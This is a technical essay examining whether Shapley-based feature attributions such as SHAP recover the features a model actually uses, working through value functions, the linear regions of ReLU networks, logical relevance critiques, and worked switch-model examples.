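# Do Shapley-based local feature attributions recover the features a model actually uses?

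## Shapley values, gradients and the linear pieces of a ReLU network

A feature attribution gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score meant to measure how much that feature contributed to one prediction. Many such scores are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who produced it. In machine learning, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

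Suppose a lender's neural network turns down a loan application, and an auditor runs a Shapley tool to find out whether the network used the applicant's postcode. The tool gives income a score of −0.8, existing debt −0.5 and postcode −0.3. The auditor can check this result for a large class of networks, those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU network computes a linear formula around almost any input, and anyone who has the weights can write that formula down and see whether it includes the postcode. People disagree about what counts as "use", but the formula gives the auditor something exact to compare with the Shapley score.

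### Scores for a single case

van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, defines a local explanation of a model f at an input x as a vector φ(f, x), a list of numbers that depends on both the model and the input. One of the thesis's examples is a bank loan. The inputs include the applicant's current debt and number of children, the output is the amount the person can borrow, and each entry of the vector should explain how important one input was for that amount. A global explanation, by contrast, ranks the features for the model as a whole.

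Calling Shapley attributions "local" is slightly misleading, because the scores are for one case but their calculation can use cases far from it. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) give the example of a model that predicts the probability that person A will crash a car. The Shapley values for A add up to the difference between that probability and the mean probability over everyone with a driving licence, including drivers who are nothing like A.

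### Revealing the features one at a time

The calculation starts from a value function v, which assigns a number to each set S of features. For predictions, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S are fixed at the applicant's values and the others vary. This is the average prediction when S is empty and the prediction for this applicant when S contains every feature.

Now reveal the features in some order and note how much v changes at each step. The change at feature i's step is its marginal contribution in that order, and its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all orders. With d features,

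φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factorials only count orders: the members of S can arrive in |S|! ways before i, the remaining features can arrive in (d − |S| − 1)! ways after it, and there are d! orders in all. With three features there are six orders. Feature 1 comes first in two of them and last in two, so each of those contributions gets weight 1/3. It comes second behind feature 2 in one order and second behind feature 3 in another, and those contributions get 1/6 each.

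In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with unrevealed features set to zero. Revealing x₁ first leaves the output at 0, and revealing x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ is credited with the whole increase. In the opposite order, x₁ is credited with all of it. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so each feature gets 1/2.

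Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties. Stated for predictions, they are:

- Efficiency, also called completeness. The scores sum to the prediction minus the average background prediction, where the background is the reference input or distribution that supplies values for unrevealed features.
- Symmetry. Two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same score.
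- Linearity. If a model is a weighted sum of two models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- The null player property. A feature that never changes the value function receives exactly zero.

Efficiency holds because the steps along any one order add up to the actual prediction minus the average prediction, so their averages over all orders do too. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof of uniqueness. We can shift v so that it is zero when no features are revealed. For each non-empty set T of features, define a simple game that has value 1 once all of T is revealed and 0 before that. By the null player property, each feature outside T gets 0, and by symmetry and efficiency, each feature in T gets 1/|T|. Every value function shifted this way is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines its attributions.

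The null player property guarantees a feature a score of zero only when revealing it leaves v unchanged, whichever other features have already been revealed, even if most of the applicant's data is still unrevealed. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states a version for the model itself, called Dummy, which requires a feature to score zero if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have. An auditor will rely on the null player property because it looks like a guarantee that unused features score zero, but neither version covers a feature that matters for some applicants and has no effect for this one.

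### Filling in the unrevealed features

A model normally cannot run with some of its input features missing, so those features have to be filled in. The two usual ways of filling them in give different value functions.

The marginal value function, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], fills in the open features from the background and ignores any dependence between them and the revealed ones. Here x_S holds the applicant's revealed values, and X_rest comes from the background. To estimate the function, one takes a row of background data, overwrites the features in S with the applicant's values, runs the model on the result, and averages the outputs over many rows. The conditional value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], fills in the open features from their distribution given the revealed ones, so a high revealed income would also raise the filled-in savings. Many papers call the marginal version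 "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

If the features are independent, the revealed values carry no information about the others, and the two functions coincide. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and the input is (1, 1, 1). With independent normal features, both versions give the scores 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ instead have correlation ρ, the marginal scores stay the same, but the conditional scores change. Under the conditional version, revealing x₂ also changes the expected value of x₃ from 0 to ρ, so x₂ contributes 2 + 3ρ if it is revealed before x₃ and 2 − 2ρ if it is revealed after. The average is 2 + ρ/2, and by the same arithmetic x₃ gets 3 − ρ/2. The correlation moves credit between the two features although the model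 has not changed. In more extreme cases, the conditional version credits a feature that does not appear in the model.

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko proposed Shapley values for explaining individual predictions some years before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced their best-known name, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee argued that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form. They also presented their own uniqueness theorem, which required consistency (if a feature's contributions rise or stay level, its score must not fall) and dropped symmetry as redundant. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample showing that symmetry is not redundant, and proves the theorem with symmetry restored.

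Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, but they assumed independent features to make the calculation practical, which in effect replaces the conditional version with the marginal one. Aas and colleagues regard this substitution as an error and propose better estimates of the conditional distribution. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is correct and the original definition was wrong. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of some inputs, one sets them by hand and lets the others vary as they normally do, and the resulting average is the marginal value function.

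Chen and colleagues think both camps are right, but for different purposes. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model, which favours the marginal version. A biologist looking for genes that drive a drug response cares little about one particular fitted model. In their simulation of the second case, 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones, because the conditional values spread credit over correlated genes that the sparse model had left out. The auditor's question is about the model, so on this argument the auditor needs the marginal version. A given report may not contain it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard in the field, while Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional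 Explanations*, assume independent features so that the choice makes no difference.

Common software adds its own choices. According to the SHAP package's documentation, KernelExplainer simulates a missing feature with the values that feature takes in a background dataset supplied by the user. This dataset can be the whole training set for a small problem, or a single reference value or a clustered summary for a larger one. In the x₁x₂ example, changing the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from 1/2 each to 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, even though the model and the prediction stay the same.

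The numbers are also estimates. Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v on all 2^d sets of features, or about a billion sets for 30 features. KernelExplainer instead fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of those sets, by default using 2,048 model evaluations plus two per feature. Since version 0.47.0, it also keeps only the top ten features in that regression by default. If the lender's model has 30 inputs, a score of exactly zero may come from this setting rather than from the null player property.

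### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The unit is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. While the same units stay on, the whole network computes one weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, because the off units contribute nothing, the on units pass on weighted sums, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum.

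In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) call this list the activation pattern. All inputs with the same pattern form a linear region, and the active region is the one that contains the input being explained. Each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, because every "on" or "off" condition reduces to a linear inequality in the inputs.

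A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to see the whole procedure. Let the hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ + 1),

and let the output be f = 2h₁ + h₂. Take the input (2, 1). The first sum is 3 and the second is 1, so both units are on and the output is 2·3 + 1 = 7. To get the coefficient of x₁, follow each path from x₁ to the output, multiply the weights along it, and add up the paths that run through units that are on. That gives 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. For x₂ it gives 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0. The constant is 1, from the second unit. Around (2, 1) the network therefore computes 3x₁ + 1, which is indeed 7 at this input. The second feature feeds both hidden units with non-zero weights, and yet its two contributions cancel and it drops out of the formula.

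Other inputs switch on other units and get other formulas:

| Units on | Formula in the region | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | An input in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 3x₁ + 1 | 3 | 0 | (2, 1) |
| first only | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 2 | 2 | (1, 2) |
| second only | x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 | 1 | −2 | (1, −2) |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | (−3, 1) |

A feature's local coefficient is its weight in the active region's formula. A feature is locally active if that coefficient is not zero, which is also how Amoukou and Brunel define the truly active features for a case. Only x₁ is locally active at (2, 1), while both features are locally active at (1, 2).

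The same multiplication extends to deeper networks, using matrices. Let W₀, W₁ and so on hold the weights of successive layers, and let Dᵢ be a diagonal matrix for hidden layer i, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With two hidden layers, the local coefficients are the entries of W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀, and each further layer adds another W and D. Sudjianto and colleagues prove this for any depth, with a matching expression for the constant term. If every unit in some hidden layer is off, the product is zero and the output is constant throughout the region, as in the last row of the table.

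The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. Sudjianto and colleagues count 22 within a small square for a toy network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four units. To explain a single case, though, the auditor only has to run the network once on the applicant's data, record which units are on, and multiply the matrices.

The auditor's software almost certainly does this already. Inside a region the function is linear, so its gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each input, is the list of local coefficients. This fails only for an input exactly on a boundary between regions, such as the point (1, 1) in the small network, where the second unit's sum is exactly zero. Both neighbouring formulas give an output of 4 there, so the function has no jump, but the coefficients are (3, 0) on one side and (2, 2) on the other, so there is no single gradient. Boundaries are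 infinitely thin, so inputs with continuous values will hardly ever land on one. But they can easily land close to one, and then a small change in the applicant's data is enough to change which formula applies.

For a yes-or-no classifier, the linear formula describes the raw score the network computes before converting it to a probability. The usual conversion, the logistic function, multiplies all the slopes at a given input by the same positive number, so it changes the size of the gradient but not which features are locally active.

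### The two numbers in a purely linear model

The simplest place to compare Shapley values with local coefficients is a model with only one region, f(x) = Σ aᵢxᵢ + b. Use the marginal value function. For any set S of revealed features, v(S) is b plus aᵢxᵢ for every revealed feature plus aᵢE[Xᵢ] for every open one, where E[Xᵢ] is the feature's background mean. Revealing feature i swaps aᵢE[Xᵢ] for aᵢxᵢ and changes nothing else. The marginal contribution is thus the same in every order, and so is the average:

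φᵢ = aᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

With the marginal value function, this holds whether or not the features are independent, because the mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means. Aas and colleagues derive the same formula for the conditional value function, but they need to assume independence. The explanation starts from the average prediction, b + Σ aᵢE[Xᵢ]. Lundberg and Lee give this as b alone, which is correct only if the weighted means sum to zero.

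In a linear model, the gradient for feature i is its coefficient aᵢ, so the Shapley value is the gradient times the feature's value minus its background mean, aᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). The gradient is a change in output per unit of the feature, while the Shapley value is an amount of output. The two differ most clearly when a feature is at its mean. Suppose the lender's model is linear, income has a large coefficient, and the applicant earns exactly the background average. Income then gets a Shapley value of zero, even though a rise or fall in income would change the model's output.

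Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is meant to measure. Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = X₁ + X₂, where each feature is independently either 1 or 2, and the probability of a 2 is p for the first feature and q for the second. At the input (2, 2), the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q. The model treats the two features identically and their values are equal, yet they get different credit whenever p and q differ, which Sundararajan and Najmi count as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the result makes sense because the score explains why the output deviates from its mean, and a value contributes more to that deviation the further it is from its own mean, and nothing if it is at its mean. That is a fair defence of the score as a measure of deviation, but it means that the score depends on where the applicant stands relative to everyone else, which the model's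 formula does not.

The same formula explains the result of one of the better-known tests of Shapley values. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, then set them to their means one after another, up to ten features. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so setting a feature to its mean removes exactly aᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), which is its marginal Shapley value, and the marginal ranking was bound to do well. The test supports using marginal values to tell an applicant which departures from the average hurt the application, but it doesn't show whether the scores identify the features in the model's formula.

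In a linear model, at least, a feature with a non-zero marginal Shapley value must have a non-zero coefficient, but a feature whose marginal Shapley value is zero may have one too.

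## What it means for a model to use a feature

A linear model has one formula, so listing the features it uses is easy. With two formulas it gets harder. Amoukou and Brunel give a small example which, with every coefficient set to 1, is

f(X) = X₁ + X₂ if X₆ < 0, and f(X) = X₃ + X₄ if X₆ > 0.

Suppose there are six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. X₅ does not appear in the model. X₆ is a switching feature, meaning its value helps decide which region an input falls in. A lender would have something like this switch model if it scored new customers on income and debt, and existing customers on savings and repayment history. The model's output jumps at X₆ = 0. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't reproduce the jump, but it can match the model everywhere outside an arbitrarily thin strip around X₆ = 0.

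For the input x = (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, −0.5), X₆ is negative, so the model predicts 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If X₆ were positive, it would predict 1.7. There are at least three defensible answers to which features the model used to arrive at 0.3.

| Sense of "use" | Test for a feature | Features that pass at x |
|---|---|---|
| Local activity | Its local coefficient is not zero | X₁, X₂ |
| Sufficiency | It belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction | X₁, X₂, X₆ |
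| Global dependence | Changing it changes the output at some input, not necessarily x | X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄, X₆ |

### The case for each answer

Local activity is the right sense of "use" for small changes. Around x the gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Raising X₁ by 0.05 raises the output by 0.05, while X₃ can take any value without effect. This sense suits an applicant who could pay off a little debt, or an engineer worried about measurement error. However, it leaves out X₆, even though the model outputs X₁ + X₂ only because X₆ is negative. Changing X₆ has no effect until it has risen by 0.5, when the model stops using X₁ + X₂.

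Under the sufficiency definition, the model also uses X₆. If X₁, X₂ and X₆ are held at their values, the prediction stays at 0.3 however the other three features vary. These three features form a minimal sufficient set, because freeing any of them allows the prediction to change. It is the only such set, since the second formula could apply if X₆ were left out, and with X₆ included the sum still depends on both X₁ and X₂. Guarantees require a sufficient set, which the gradient does not identify. For example, a lender needs one to promise an applicant that nothing else in the file can alter the result.

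An auditor who has to certify that a model never uses postcode for any applicant needs global dependence. In the switch model, only X₅ could be certified as unused. Global dependence gives the same list of features for every input, so it doesn't explain any particular case.

For an exact prediction, the three lists are nested. A locally active feature must be in every sufficient set, because the output changes if it is left free. A feature the function never depends on is in no minimal set, because it could always be dropped. But the sufficiency list changes if the applicant cares about the decision rather than the exact number. Suppose the lender approves whenever the output is positive. X₁, X₂ and X₆ still guarantee approval, but so do X₁, X₂, X₃ and X₄, because both formulas then give a positive number. That set needs both X₃ and X₄, since either one could make the second formula negative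 if it were −1. So X₃ and X₄ are on the sufficiency list for the approval but not for the exact output of 0.3.

From here on, a model "uses" a feature at an input if the feature is locally active there. The other two senses keep their own names. Local activity gives a definite list of features to compare with Shapley scores. At x, this list already differs from the set of features with non-zero Shapley values, which contains every feature except X₅.

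### Relevance in the logical sense

The best-known criticism of Shapley explanations defines relevance in terms of sufficiency. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a minimal sufficient set of features an abductive explanation. Each such set gives a rule, such as "if X₁ = 0.1, X₂ = 0.2 and X₆ = −0.5, then the prediction is 0.3." A feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one of these rules, and irrelevant otherwise.

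They pair this with a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if they were free to vary while all the others stayed fixed. At x there are three, {X₁}, {X₂} and {X₆}. A known duality theorem implies that exactly the same features appear in both kinds of explanation. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep or change a prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, add that such a feature is also absent from every minimal adversarial example, an input that changes the prediction by altering as few features as possible. They require minimal sets because the set of all features is always sufficient, but nobody would accept it as an explanation.

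On this account a sound score has to be zero for irrelevant features and non-zero for relevant ones. Shapley values fail both requirements, and a function of three yes-or-no features is enough to show it:

κ = (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃).

This is also a switch. If x₁ is 1 the output copies x₂, and if x₁ is 0 it copies x₃. With all eight inputs equally likely, the value function is easy to fill in for two of them:

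| Revealed features | v at (1, 0, 1), output 0 | v at (1, 1, 1), output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| x₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1/2 | 1 |
| all | 0 | 1 |

At (1, 0, 1) the only minimal sufficient set is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ is irrelevant. Yet revealing x₃ first raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4, and revealing it after x₂ raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. Revealing x₃ adds nothing only when x₁ is already known. With the usual weights, the Shapley score of x₃ is 1/3 · 1/4 + 1/6 · 1/4 = 1/8.

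The input (1, 1, 1) has two minimal sufficient sets, {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so x₁ is relevant. Revealing x₁ after x₂ adds 1/4, revealing it after x₃ subtracts 1/4, and revealing it in any other position changes nothing. The two contributions have equal weight, so they cancel and the score of x₁ is zero.

Both failures can occur in a single case. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give a function of four features in their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. At (0, 0, 1, 1), the irrelevant x₃ scores 0.083 and the relevant x₄ scores zero. In another of their examples, the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value, 0.17, compared with 0.12 for each of the three relevant features.

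### How often it happens

To find such functions, Huang and Marques-Silva went through all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features. For each function's sixteen inputs, they computed the exact Shapley values from the truth table and worked out which features were relevant.

| Failure | Functions with at least one such input |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
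| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| A non-zero irrelevant feature and a zero relevant one together | 3.96% |

These percentages can overstate how often the problems occur, because a function counts if even one of its sixteen inputs is bad. Based on the reported totals, the combined failure occurs for no more than about one input in 180, and a wrong ranking for no more than one in ten. But the problem in the first row, credit for irrelevant features, occurs in nearly all of these functions.

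A list of all Boolean functions is also a strange population, since most of them resemble nothing anyone would train. The same paper has a more realistic test, with decision trees trained on six public datasets of six to ten yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% of cases on one dataset and in 59% on another, and the rate was above half on three of the six. No relevant feature scored exactly zero. (The SHAP package had its own trouble here. Its ranking matched that of the exact Shapley values in only 3.5% of the 3,200 cases.)

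In the follow-up paper, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a relevant feature can have a score of zero in functions with arbitrarily many features. They take almost any Boolean function, make a copy of it on fresh features, and add one more feature that selects between the two. At an input where both copies receive the same values, every gain from revealing the selector is matched by an equal loss, so its score is zero. The proof gives little information about how common such functions are, because the paper's lower bounds, which they call fairly loose, cover a share of all functions that shrinks toward zero as the number of features grows.

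### From Boolean functions to regression

One could still hope that the trouble came from treating classes as numbers, or from functions with only a handful of outputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, take up both points with regression models. One of theirs is linear in pieces, which makes it directly comparable with local coefficients. Two independent features are uniform between −1/2 and 3/2, and the output is

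- x₁ if x₁ is at least 1/2,
- x₂ − 2 if both features are below 1/2,
- x₂ + 1 if x₁ is below 1/2 and x₂ is not.

At (1, 1) the first formula applies and the prediction is 1. Only x₁ is locally active, and fixing x₁ alone guarantees the prediction. The average output is 1/2 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 3/2 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are known. So x₁ contributes +1/2 when it comes first and −1/2 when it comes second, for a score of 0, while x₂ contributes 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for a score of 1/2. The scores therefore attribute the whole difference between the prediction and the average to x₂, which does not appear in the formula that applies at (1, 1).

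The exact zero depends on the choice of constants. Replacing x₂ − 2 with x₂ − 1 changes the scores to −1/8 for x₁ and 3/8 for x₂. The reversal is no longer perfect, but the ranking is still wrong, so the ranking error does not depend on those exact constants.

This function has jumps, which many trained models do not. Létoffé and colleagues therefore construct a family of continuous functions with a limited rate of change, in which the relevant feature scores zero and the irrelevant one scores α, a parameter they can make as large as they like. They also sketch versions that are differentiable any number of times. So smoothness alone does not prevent misleading scores, but we cannot tell from hand-built examples how often a trained regression model behaves this way.

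### Were Shapley values ever meant to measure relevance?

A defender of Shapley values can accept all these calculations and still deny that they show a mistake. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and they were not defined to test whether a feature is logically relevant.

An example from *Explainability is Not a Game* can be used to test this reply. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The prediction is always 1 for honours students. For the others, it is 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, and 0 for students in science or the humanities. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, the prediction is 1, and the Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 1/12 for the urban home and −1/2 for science.

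These scores make sense as statements about averages. With all twelve combinations equally likely, the average prediction is about 1.42. Learning that the student is in science rules out the arts students' predictions of 4 and 7 and lowers the average to 0.5. Learning the student's honours status always moves the average to 1, which lowers it if nothing else is known and raises it if science is already known. Over all orders, these changes cancel. The scores also don't violate the null player property, because field of study does change the value function. Janzing and colleagues defended this reading for linear models, and under it the objection succeeds.

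This does not fully answer the complaint, though, because people have promised users more than the mathematical property guarantees. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, in a passage that Huang and Marques-Silva quote, explained the property to mean that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. A student adviser who knows that sentence and sees a zero beside honours status will probably conclude that it played no part, when in fact honours status alone determines the prediction. The plain-language explanation is therefore misleading here, even though the property itself still holds.

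Relevance isn't a neutral standard either. In the three-feature switch at (1, 0, 1), x₃ counts as irrelevant, yet flipping x₁ changes the output only because x₃ is 1. At (1, 0, 0), x₃ counts as relevant, and flipping x₁ alone does nothing. At both inputs, x₃ affects what would have happened on the other side of the switch, but the definition reflects this only at the second. Someone who asks "what if I had been in the other group?" has good reason to want that information. The definition is also all-or-nothing, because one possible exception, however improbable, makes a set of features insufficient.

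*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) quotes a different defence of SHAP from Zezhen Dawn He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge that others have found limitations in it but point to its wide use and to discoveries made with its help. The paper replies that popularity cannot establish rigour, and calls for a reassessment of the main conclusions that rest on SHAP. That reply is fair, but the counterexamples do not show that those discoveries were wrong. A scientist who uses the scores to pick candidates for an experiment can also test those candidates, whereas a rejected loan applicant has no such check on the scores.

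### Changing the value function

The critics have since moved closer to the defenders. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, attribute the flaws solely to the value function and keep Shapley's formula. The replacement value function, from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, sets v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 if it is not. Political scientists measure voting power in the same way, by counting how often adding a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

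For the switch model at x, the new game has value 1 when X₁, X₂ and X₆ are all revealed and 0 otherwise, so each of the three gets 1/3 and the other features get 0. For the three-feature function at (1, 1, 1), the scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The feature x₂ gets the most credit because it is in both minimal sets.

The repair loses a good deal of information. X₁ and X₂ contributed 0.1 and 0.2 to the prediction but receive the same score, and they would still do so if X₂ had contributed 0.9. No score is ever negative, so the applicant cannot tell which facts helped and which hurt. The scores always sum to 1 instead of to the gap between the prediction and the average. For a regression model, someone also has to choose how large a difference in the output counts as a change.

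These scores are also hard to compute. A zero score now means that a feature is irrelevant, so computing the scores exactly is at least as hard as deciding relevance. Létoffé and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even for a class of Boolean circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. They also offer a partial fix that takes less computation, which is to run the SHAP package on a yes-or-no model of whether the prediction stays the same. They tested it on six small decision trees, each with 16 or 24 possible cases. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 4 to 15 of the cases per tree, and the modified version never did. They do not claim that the modified version is reliable in general, since its value function can still fail on Boolean classifiers.

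For larger models, a tool called nuSHAP estimates the repaired scores and tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. This weakens the guarantee and can remove it entirely. For example, if the sample is a training set in which no other applicant has exactly the same income as the one being explained, income alone passes the test whether or not it is sufficient.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets and concluded that the two had essentially no correlation. But the average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied more than this conclusion suggests. It was 0.0 on images of handwritten digits, about 0.7 on one of the small Boolean datasets, and 0.84 on the iris flower data. The comparison also doesn't include an independent record of which features each model used, so even a complete mismatch would only confirm that the tools measure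 different things.

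## How a feature with no local effect receives Shapley credit

At the input x = (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, −0.5), the switch model outputs X₁ + X₂ = 0.3, so X₃ and X₄ have no local effect. Yet X₃ and X₄ receive larger Shapley values than X₁ and X₂.

### The switch model's scores

Every feature is uniform between −1 and 1, so its mean is zero, and a feature we have not yet revealed adds nothing to the average output. The value function then depends on whether we already know X₆:

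- While X₆ is unknown, each formula applies half the time. v(S) is half the sum of whichever of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ we know.
- Once we know that X₆ is negative, only the first formula counts. v(S) is the sum of whichever of x₁ and x₂ we know.

X₃ adds x₃/2 if it comes before X₆ and nothing if it comes after. Each happens in half of all orders, so its Shapley value is x₃/4. X₁ adds x₁/2 before X₆ and x₁ after it, so its value is 3x₁/4. Revealing X₆ adds half of x₁ and x₂ and subtracts half of x₃ and x₄, counting only the features already revealed. Each of these four comes before X₆ in half the orders, so the value of X₆ is (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/4. X₅ never changes the expected output, so its value is zero.

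| Feature | Local coefficient | Shapley value | Score at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 3x₁/4 | 0.075 |
| X₂ | 1 | 3x₂/4 | 0.15 |
| X₃ | 0 | x₃/4 | 0.225 |
| X₄ | 0 | x₄/4 | 0.2 |
| X₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₆ | 0 | (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/4 | −0.35 |

The average prediction is zero, so efficiency requires the scores to sum to the prediction itself, 0.3, and they do. But the two features that produce the prediction rank below the two that have no effect on it.

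The order X₃, X₁, X₆, X₄, X₂, X₅ shows where the credit comes from. The average output starts at 0 and moves to 0.45, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. At the third step, X₆ lowers it by 0.4, removing the 0.45 that X₃ added and doubling the 0.05 from X₁. From then on the average output doesn't depend on X₃, but the 0.45 still counts toward X₃'s score, and its removal counts against X₆.

Oddly, changing a feature's value can change the Shapley scores even when it has no effect on the output. If X₃ drops from 0.9 to −0.9, the model still outputs 0.3, but the score of X₃ goes from 0.225 to −0.225 and the score of X₆ goes from −0.35 to 0.1.

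The input x is an unusually bad case. X₃ outranks X₁ only when |x₃| is more than three times |x₁|. Among inputs drawn at random from the same uniform distributions, both inactive formula features outrank both active ones at 1 input in 54, and at least one inactive feature outranks at least one active one at 7 inputs in 18.

### When the other formula is rare or common

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) introduced the switch example in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, using Gaussian features and X₅ as the switch. They showed that a feature in the unused formula scores K · aᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), which is its Shapley value in a purely linear model multiplied by a constant K. They left K as a sum over sets of features, but it simplifies to half the probability that the unused formula applies, however many features the model has. The factor of one half is the probability that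 the feature comes before the switch in a random ordering of the features.

By the same reasoning, a feature in the active formula receives 1 − K times its linear-model score. If 2% of customers had a positive X₆, the score of X₃ at x would fall to 0.009 and the score of X₁ would rise to 0.099. If 98% did, X₃ would score 0.441 and X₁ would score 0.051. Both inactive features outrank both active ones at x whenever the other formula applies to more than 40% of customers. The scores are therefore least reliable as a guide to the active formula for customers whose formula the lender rarely uses.

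### The formula for any number of boxes

Theorem 2.1 of Amoukou and Brunel, from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, extends this calculation to any function that is linear on axis-aligned boxes, provided the features are independent. Box k restricts each feature i to an interval Aᵢₖ, which may be its whole range, and inside the box the model computes Σ aᵢₖxᵢ + bₖ. The Shapley value of feature i is then a sum of one contribution per box, φᵢ = Σₖ φᵢₖ, where

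φᵢₖ = ( 1[xᵢ ∈ Aᵢₖ] / P(Xᵢ ∈ Aᵢₖ) − 1 ) · Σ w(S) vₖ(S)

  + aᵢₖ ( xᵢ − E[Xᵢ | Xᵢ ∈ Aᵢₖ] ) · Σ w(S) qₖ(S).

Both sums run over the sets S that exclude i, and w(S) is the usual Shapley weight. 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. vₖ(S) is the box's share of the value function, meaning the average output when inputs outside the box count as zero. qₖ(S) is zero if the value of i, or of any feature in S, lies outside the box's interval for that feature. Otherwise, it is the probability that all the remaining features fall inside their intervals.

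The first term credits a feature for changing the probability that the input falls in the box. That probability rises if xᵢ lies in the box's interval and drops to zero if it lies outside. The term multiplies this change by the output the box was contributing on average. It is zero for any feature the box doesn't restrict.

The second term gives a feature credit for its coefficient. It is the linear-model score, computed with the feature's mean inside the box instead of its overall mean, multiplied by the chance that the input falls in the box, averaged over the orders. The box does not have to be the active region.

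To recover the score of X₃, take the box where X₆ is negative first. X₃ has coefficient zero there and the box does not restrict it, so both terms vanish. In the box where X₆ is positive, the first term vanishes again, but the coefficient is 1 and the mean is 0, so the second term is x₃ · Σ w(S) qₖ(S). If S contains X₆, then qₖ(S) is zero, because x₆ = −0.5 lies outside the box. If it doesn't, qₖ(S) is the probability that X₆ is positive, which is 1/2. The sets without X₆ carry half the total weight, so the result is x₃ · 1/2 · 1/2 = x₃/4. (The proof in the paper's appendix drops a factor of 1/P(Xᵢ ∈ Aᵢₖ) from the second term. That factor is 1 for X₃, so either version gives x₃/4.)

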